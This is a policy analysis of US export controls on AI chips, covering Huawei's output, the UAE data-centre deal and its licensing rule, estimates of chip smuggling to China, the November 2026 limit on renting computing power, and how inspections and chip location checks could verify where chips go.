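Huawei does not publish how many accelerators it makes. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that the company would make no more than 200,000 that year. By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 AI computing systems, each combining hundreds of chips, to more than 370 customers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. If each system had 384 chips, like the large one Huawei sold in 2025, the total would be about 384,000 chips. This is a rough guess because customers may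 have bought systems of different sizes.

Chinese customers want far more chips than Huawei can supply. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. About 9,100 of Nvidia's R200s would match them in raw 8-bit speed. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing a shortage of components. Its accelerators currently lack the low price and quick delivery that helped sell Chinese drones.

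### Who buys Huawei's chips outside China

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company had no plans for a full international expansion because it could not meet demand in China (Pan, Hall and colleagues, 2026, *Huawei fordert Nvidia mit neuen KI-Chips heraus*). It does sell limited volumes to some countries where demand is especially strong, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, but Xu did not name them.

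Malaysia is the best-documented possible customer. In September 2026 it was considering Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a government AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), meant to keep national data under domestic control. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear. In May 2025 a deputy minister had announced a national AI system based on Huawei's chips, but the government withdrew the statement within about a day.

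Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Huawei has looked into sales in Egypt and was considering offering Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Neither is an example of a treaty ally or Gulf partner choosing Huawei for a national project.

Malaysia was considering Huawei while its companies could still buy from Nvidia, two months before BIS required a licence for advanced chips going there. American refusal to sell therefore can't explain its interest either. The requirement may make Huawei more attractive, or it may make officials more careful about offending Washington.

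BIS claims authority over Huawei's chips too. It warned in May 2025 that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D anywhere in the world risked breaking American rules, because Huawei had probably used American software or equipment to produce them. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia was considering a chip the warning covered. A Frankfurt bank with American customers would probably take the warning seriously, but a government data centre that Washington had already cut off would have less to lose.

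### The New York Fed's study of lost customers

The best statistical evidence on what happens after a refusal comes from China. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists. They found 732 listed Chinese companies and institutions and could match 92 of them to American suppliers in a commercial database of business relationships.

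To measure the effect on share prices, they looked at 250 listings between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 American suppliers. For each supplier they estimated how its shares usually moved with the market, then compared the predicted return with the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

They added up these differences from 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after it. Suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than predicted, or $857 million for the average company. Multiplied by 156 companies, this gives a loss of about $130 billion.

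For longer-term effects, the researchers compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no newly listed customer. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after it:

effect = (change at affected companies) − (change at similar companies)

The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, relative to the comparison group. They did not gain enough customers in the United States or friendly countries to replace the Chinese customers they lost.

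The listed Chinese companies adapted better by replacing lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing non-American suppliers earned more revenue after the listings, and the increase was larger for those in countries allied with the United States. Chinese chipmakers, for example, kept buying ASML's machines for years after Washington restricted comparable American technology.

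The $130 billion measures investors' fears within a few weeks, and some of it may reflect worries about further restrictions. It does not measure lost research. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) cites the study, giving its estimate as more than $150 billion, to argue that controls weaken companies' incentive to invest in new technology. It proposes tax credits to make up for the lost sales. But the study found no significant fall in capital spending and reports no result for research budgets, so the claim about incentives rests on other evidence about market size.

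### Why an ally might respond differently

China had a large electronics industry and a government determined to expand it, advantages that Germany would lack as a buyer. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) argues that American controls have often strengthened this push for self-reliance. Listed Chinese companies also knew that BIS would usually refuse a licence, so they had a strong reason to find a permanent replacement. A German company that expected approval after a few months might wait instead.

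Chinese companies could also turn to suppliers in allied countries, many of which American rules did not yet cover. Most of the products in the study were not accelerators, and a company that is refused an ordinary electronic part can often buy it from another maker. A German company that was refused an accelerator could not turn to Samsung or TSMC in the same way.

American sellers would suffer less from losing an ally's business during a shortage. The companies in the study struggled to find new customers, but Nvidia currently would not. Over time, however, losing allies could cost Nvidia more than the study suggests, because the allies are the wealthy countries that might replace its lost Chinese customers.

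After BIS listed some Chinese companies, American suppliers also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that it had not listed, probably because they feared that those customers would pass goods on. Exporters could well treat some buyers in allied countries the same way. They must now check a foreign data centre's customers, and may decide that a small operator in Poland with many overseas customers isn't worth the legal risk, even if it could lawfully buy the chips. The operator would then need a substitute.

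### What governments are buying

Many of allies' own AI projects still involve American companies. The Center for a New American Security tracks government-backed efforts to build national AI capacity outside the United States and China. In the first edition of its tracker, from April 2026, about 70% of projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company, or roughly 55% of all projects.

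CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts as a partner any company whose technology a project critically depends on, even without a signed partnership. A government that buys Nvidia's chips through a dealer is therefore counted as having Nvidia as a partner. The index counts projects rather than computing power, so a French machine with 112 AMD chips, which cost about $26 million, counts the same as Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

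The August update covers 184 projects and shows some movement:

| Measure | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with no disclosed foreign partner | 31% | 37% |
| Infrastructure projects using Nvidia's chips | 52% | 45% |

The April figure for Nvidia comes from Benzinga's *Nvidia Powers 52% Of Sovereign AI Projects* (2026).

These numbers can be read as evidence that substitution is weak, since even governments that explicitly want independence mostly buy American technology. A national data centre may free a country from American cloud companies, but it still needs accelerators, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine one outside China that avoids American technology entirely in the near term. The fall in Nvidia's share may also be poor evidence of substitution. For example, Spain's planned health-computing project lists only Spanish and EU partners because its accelerator supplier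 has not been announced. If it later buys Nvidia's accelerators, it will be counted among the projects that use Nvidia.

The other reading is that substitution has only begun. The index listed one project at the start of 2023 and now lists projects in 67 countries. About half of the projects added since January 2026 have no disclosed foreign partner. More governments are training their own models from scratch, partly because they fear losing access to foreign ones. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) argues that not even America's closest allies will accept full dependence on American AI. Chips take longer to replace than models because a country needs designers, factories and software that work together.

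For accelerators, the first reading fits the evidence better over the next few years, because allied designers are small, Huawei is short of chips and American rules cover most of the alternatives. But three years of projects are weak evidence about the next fifteen, since replacements can take a long time to build. Galileo, for example, took 17 years to get from proposal to first services.

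## Whether easier exports move data centres abroad

A government that cannot replace American chips can still buy them and run them in its own country. This worries people who want to keep computing power in the United States, because a data centre built in Abu Dhabi might otherwise have been built in Texas.

Where data centres are built is a separate question from where chips are made, which is mostly Taiwan. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on advanced chips imported for customers elsewhere, which gave sellers a reason to ship chips for Abu Dhabi directly from Taiwan, Mondaq reports. Some chipmaking is moving to the United States. TSMC's first Arizona factory already makes advanced chips, and the company plans five more there, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). The United States would not lose those factories if exports to the Emirates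 became easier.

### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and announced a campus of data centres that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. That is about a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Khazna, a unit of the Emirati AI company G42, is building the campus. Its first project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre planned with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

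The chips needed separate approval, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, writes in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that reported agreements suggest G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. It thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

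Little of this was running by late 2026. In August a Khazna executive said workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and customers would get them before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). On 23 November Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction. In a satellite image, Epoch AI found no computing power in operation and no clear evidence of work on further buildings. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where construction began about a year earlier, already had 0.6 gigawatts in March 2026.

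The war with Iran has made the rest of the campus less certain. In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. Six months later Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the damaged zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The Emirates has since been revising its plans for the campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Epoch AI still expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion.

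### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS took the Emirates off two lists of countries of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons, and moved the country into group A:5. For most countries, that would have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips. But BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates and exempted only certain buyers, according to the Federal Register.

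| Buyer in the Emirates | Advanced chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization for other sensitive goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No |
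| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them |

Egan, Leiter and colleagues call the rule a meaningful liberalisation in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, while the law firm Morgan Lewis stresses in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that it does not generally ease chip exports to the country. Both descriptions are fair. The companies behind the largest projects can now buy chips without a licence, and the rule does not limit how many, but an ordinary Emirati company is no better off. BIS kept this arrangement in its November 2026 rule.

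G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for renewed approval. The rule does not explain what becoming a US company involves. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) suggests several possibilities, including registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting the most sensitive parts of the business under American control. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the current approval than to restructure the companies.

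If G42 became an American company, ownership statistics would show computing power returning to the United States even though every chip stayed in Abu Dhabi.

BIS justifies the rule partly by citing the Emirates' military partnership with the United States and help during the war with Iran. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the promise to MGX, which had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). However much each motive mattered, an ally without the Emirates' money or military role might not get the same terms.

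Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, won approval in November 2025 for as many chips as G42, but the July rule did not exempt the company from licensing. Humain plans up to 500 megawatts of data centres, starting with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Epoch AI. Those chips have roughly the computing power of 45,000 older H100s.

### Investment in the United States

The Emirates reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure when the Bureau of Industry and Security eased the rules, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). However, the July rule does not make access to chips conditional on that promise. Washington may have its clearest chance to enforce it in April 2027, if G42 has to ask for a renewal.

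Matching the cost of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI estimates at $37.9 billion, would bring the United States enough money for a data centre of about the same size. The projects visible so far are smaller. EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. That makes 80 megawatts in total, compared with 200 for the first phase in Abu Dhabi. MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which may use the money to rent or build more computing power.

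Matching investment can pay for buildings and power stations, but it does not increase the supply of chips in the short run. If chips are scarce, an Emirati-funded data centre in Texas has to outbid other American buyers for them.

### Each country's share of computing power

Epoch AI has estimated national shares in two ways. For its 2025 estimate, it added up the performance of the large AI computer clusters it could identify. For its October 2026 estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, it used customs records and figures for China's own production to work out where chips sold since 2022 have gone.

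| Estimate | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Chips since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

The difference between 75% and 72% is not good evidence that the American share has fallen. The 2025 data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and some Chinese ones are hard to find. The two methods could easily give results three percentage points apart even if the American share had not changed. The share of countries other than the United States and China may have grown, but the same limits in the data make that uncertain. The safest conclusion is that the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in 2025 and still does.

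The figures also depend on whether one counts chips by location, user or owner. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's computing power equals that of about 2.8 million H100 chips. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, puts the world total at 17.1 million. China's share would then be about 16%, but the Chinese figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, but some of their chips are outside the United States.

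Easy access to chips does not by itself attract data centres. Germany and Japan can buy accelerators without a licence, yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes their role in AI computing as marginal. The United Arab Emirates faced stricter rules but now has one of the largest projects outside the United States. Looser controls made the project possible, but companies chose Abu Dhabi over Frankfurt because it offered cheap energy, available land and a government willing to invest.

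Even a project of this size would change the national shares only slightly. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. That would be 12% of Stanford's world total, but the total is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. After two more years at that rate, the total would be:

17.1 million × 2.6² ≈ 116 million

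Stargate UAE would then have just under 2% of the world's computing power. If all its chips would otherwise have gone to American data centres, the project would lower the American share by about two percentage points. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped about as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026. The full five-gigawatt campus would lower the American share more, but most of it is still only planned.

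### Would the exported chips have run at home?

The effect of an export on American computing power depends on whether chips or places to run them are scarcer. Let C be the number of chips that factories make in a year, P the number that American data centres have the power and space to run, and X the number exported. The loss at home is:

loss = min(C, P) − min(C − X, P)

Suppose factories make 1 million chips and 200,000 go abroad.

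| Chips that American data centres can run | Running at home with no exports | Running at home after exports | Loss at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1 million | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 900,000 | 900,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | None |

Each exported chip means one fewer in American data centres if they have room for every chip. If they can run only 800,000, exporting the surplus doesn't reduce the number they run, because those chips would otherwise have sat in a warehouse.

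Until 2025, the case in the bottom row described some companies' situation reasonably well. CNAS says power for data centres was the most common limit on AI companies' growth in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked data centres with power. Zanon cites 2,300 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to the American grid. That figure shows how slow connections are, but it is a poor measure of how many chips are idle for lack of power, because most of the queue consists of proposed power plants and batteries, many of which will never be built.

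In 2026 chips became a tighter limit than power. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January that the bottleneck was his company's supply of silicon wafers, "not the power consumption", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February that it had returned to chips. Company leaders have an interest in how people see these shortages, but CNAS also cites evidence from factories and prices. Use of TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometre chips rose from about 70% in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year. Renting an H100 now costs more than it did several years ago, although newer chips are much faster. In November 2026 Epoch AI still said demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

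American buyers would probably have taken most of the chips that an Emirati buyer gave up. According to CNAS, when sales of Nvidia's H200 to China stalled in March 2026, the company moved factory capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. This counts against Howell's argument that Nvidia cannot simply switch between the two products. Redirecting an Emirati order for current models would be even easier, which strengthens the case for serving American buyers first during a shortage.

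CNAS nevertheless wants the United States to keep exporting to allies. It says most exported chips go to data centres that American companies are building abroad. When those companies say chips are their main constraint, they are assuming they can install chips at their foreign sites. If the United States stopped these exports, space and power could become the main constraint again.

The middle row of the table shows how this can happen. Suppose American data centres can run 900,000 chips and foreign ones can run another 300,000. If companies had only 1 million chips to fill those 1.2 million places, they would say that chips are scarce. But if Washington banned all exports, 100,000 chips would have nowhere to run. Banning exports to a single project of 100,000 chips would leave none idle, because other foreign sites could take that project's chips.

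No published estimate shows how many more chips American data centres could use if exports stopped. The 2026 evidence suggests that most of the chips for a single project such as Stargate UAE would otherwise have been used in the United States. This is much less certain for all exports to allies combined.

The answer may also change before Stargate UAE is complete. TSMC expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while Epoch AI expects the project to reach full size in 2028. If power is the main limit by then, sending the last chips to Abu Dhabi may only slightly reduce computing power in the United States. Companies also plan around both limits. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

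### What the host country gains

A host country earns money by selling land and electricity and by taxing profits. The Emirates taxes most corporate profits at 9%, or 15% for large multinational companies. If an American-owned data centre there made $2 billion a year in profit, the country would collect up to $300 million of it in tax. If G42 owned the data centre, the after-tax profit would go to its shareholders, many of whom are Emirati, so ownership can be worth much more to the host than tax.

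The skills that move abroad are mainly those for building and running data centres. Khazna already operates about 30 of them, and its engineers are learning to deliver power and cooling on a much larger scale. Running Nvidia's chips does not teach the engineers to design or make them. Still, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, quoted by EnterpriseAM, argues that involvement in America's computing industry will give the Gulf more autonomy over time.

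The host also gains physical control of the data centres. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cyber security, said operators must protect data centres as "sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). Al Kuwaiti was talking about security, but a government that guards a site could also cut its electricity or data cables, keep staff out or seize the equipment.

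Seizure would be risky for the host, because Washington could stop sales of new chips. A threat to switch off the power would be easier to carry out and reverse, and it could give the host leverage over a company such as OpenAI if that company had no spare capacity elsewhere. The Emirates also relies on American military support, so it could lose much more than chip sales in such a dispute.

### What the United States keeps

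If Microsoft owns and runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the United States keeps much of its control over how the chips are used. Microsoft decides who can rent them, and Washington can order it to cut off a customer. The company can also delete its models or move its work to another country. Much of the profit goes to American shareholders. The United States gives up the local jobs and some tax revenue, and it cannot protect the building as it could one in Texas. American ownership does not prevent attacks by a third country, as the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres showed.

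Washington has less control if G42 owns the chips and OpenAI rents them. It can order OpenAI to leave, but G42 would keep the chips and could look for other customers. American export rules would still apply to resale and to some uses, and Washington could refuse to supply more chips. G42 has said it intends to track its chips and let American officials see who is using them (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). These measures depend more on G42's cooperation than orders to an American owner would.

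BIS wants G42 to become American, possibly because selling the majority stake to Americans would give the US government authority over the owner as well as the chips. Registering the company in Delaware without a sale would change much less, because the same Emirati shareholders could still choose the managers.

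## Whether chips sold to partners reach restricted buyers

US officials care who owns a foreign data centre partly because the owner decides who else can use the chips. A Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's best accelerators can still get computing power through a partner state by diversion, in which a buyer or middleman secretly passes on the chips, or by remote access, in which the company rents chips over a network while they stay in a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

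Washington loses more control when restricted buyers get smuggled chips than when they rent chips in a data centre, because a data centre can cut off a tenant in minutes but nobody can recall a smuggled chip. The tenant still keeps any model it has already trained. Sending advanced chips to China without a licence has been illegal since 2022, but until November 2026 most companies thought they could lawfully rent such chips to Chinese customers.

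### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, or about 3% of the world's total. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates:

- **Chips leaving the legal supply chain:** Epoch AI added up cases from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it for smuggling that nobody noticed. The result was about 530,000.
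- **Chips on sale in China:** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added chips that buyers obtained without a seller. The result was about 700,000.

The first estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose the known cases brought 130,000 H100-equivalents into China. If they make up 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 160,000. If they make up 25%, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, it is 520,000, and at 10% it is 1.3 million. Epoch AI based the 25% figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

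CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) based its estimate on a model of two smuggling routes, one in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers and another in which real cloud companies buy in bulk and pass on part of the order. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks where accelerators go and gives its estimate in electrical power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

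| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years" | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

Tom's Hardware converts the 1.5 gigawatts into 1.5 million to 2.1 million chips by dividing it by the power rating of a single chip. The number is lower if the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and the rest of each server.

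The first three estimates agree partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS approach to count sellers. Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of $3.2 billion is large. The gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average in the largest American prosecution.

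### The cases in court

Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping records and more than $50 million wired from China. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

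The largest case is still an allegation. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of equipment, and $510 million of it went on to China. Prosecutors say the men filled a building with non-working replica servers to fool inspectors. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspectors' visit (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

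This case accounts for half of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. A second unproven case, involving the Singaporean company Megaspeed, accounts for almost two-fifths. Epoch AI allows for the chance that some of those chips never reached China, but its first estimate would be much lower if both cases proved unfounded.

Smugglers can also falsely declare a close ally as the destination without any company there taking part. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 Nvidia B300 servers, 74 of which reached China. Tom's Hardware reports that the suspects declared Japan as the destination.

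### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed runs data centres in Malaysia and spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a significant risk of diversion, which it could do without proving that any chip had reached China.

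Whether Megaspeed diverted chips is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had recorded only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or at sites missing from Nvidia's count. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

Megaspeed says it obeys American export rules. Apex, another listed company, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had lent Megaspeed money. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

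The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when news outlets reported a relationship between Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. China calls the suspicion groundless. The reports may explain why Washington acted when it did, but they are not evidence of where the chips went.

### The limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

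In October 2023 BIS banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether it covered renting out the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

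The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 directly covers renting computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know the data centre gives companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 758 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. By comparison, South Korea's SK Telecom used at least 1,024 H200s to train its national model. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work, so a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and run separate jobs on them.

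Suppliers must find out how the data centre checks who owns its customers, but checking ownership may not be enough. Holland & Knight points out that a customer with no Chinese owner also counts as restricted if it trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A data centre in Frankfurt, for example, would therefore need to know something about its customers' customers.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. BIS treats switching chips to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even if the servers stay where they are. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

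BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a shopping site or social network shows each user. Commerce said these systems do not pose the same security threat, according to HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*. The data centre may use the exempt capacity only for these systems, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

A condition on how buyers use the chips is hard to check, because the same chips can also train a language model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. But nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work, and distinguishing one kind of AI training from another is even harder.

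### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

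BIS's position looks stronger for new sales than for chips already in place. BIS has long controlled exports based on how the buyer will use the goods, but once the chips are in place, the only new event may be a rental contract. Companies may never get a clear answer, because the Export Control Reform Act limits court review of BIS's decisions and an operator that needs more American chips has good reason to comply anyway.

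BIS also says the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. An operator that relied on the earlier advice could now face penalties for business it thought was legal.

### Why five countries now need licences

BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the licence list in the same rule because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. The Commerce secretary can add other countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Officials will judge each application partly on how well the country enforces export controls and works with BIS. The rule kept the existing requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for the government and approved companies.

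Sales figures can exaggerate the risk that chips reach restricted buyers. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics but used only 1% of the chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. Many multinational companies handle their orders there, so this gap does not measure smuggling.

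American-owned buyers in the five countries do not need a licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, destination, products and quantities. The exemption probably exists because Washington can give orders to an American parent company. It does not cover the rule on remote access, so an Amazon data centre in Singapore still needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

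American ownership does not rule out smuggling. Hao Global was an American company, and in October 2026 authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server company. An indictment alleges that more than $300 million of its servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to *5G CATS* (2026). But both companies sold hardware, and the large cloud companies that benefit most from the exemption have far more to lose.

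### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore offered to help American officials inspect data centres. Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against companies that use it to evade them. Singapore is seeking "trusted access" to chips for its own companies. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American authorities did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, particularly in the Super Micro case.

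Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "we will comply" and played down the damage. The government promised to tell data centres not to serve the blacklisted companies. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that in the worst case the bank CIMB considered, six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of data-centre construction would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

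Both governments are cooperating, but their companies may have to choose between customers. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, by Okun and Viterale, quotes Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who sums up Washington's message to buyers of American chips as "You can't have Chinese customers, period."

### Inspections

The United States could approve a sale and check where the chips go instead of refusing it. BIS has few people to do this. It had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that BIS asked for 40 more officers abroad for fiscal 2027, along with 290 enforcement agents at home. These officers monitor all controlled products, including aircraft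 parts and machine tools. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double BIS's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a share f of a buyer's chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n of them at random, the chance of finding nothing wrong is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

In Megaspeed's case, the reported gap was 50,000 of 136,000 chips, or 37%. An inspector who asked to see ten randomly chosen chips would miss a gap that size only about 1% of the time. The inspector would need a reliable list of serial numbers, though, and most buyers do not have to keep an inventory for BIS. The inspector would also have to confirm that the servers work, or replicas like those in the Super Micro indictment could pass inspection.

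Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners send in chips for inspection, so that inspectors don't have to travel. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have to send those chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year because of faults, so removing a few more would be a small burden.

### Location checks built into chips

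A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question, the chip answers with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than:

distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

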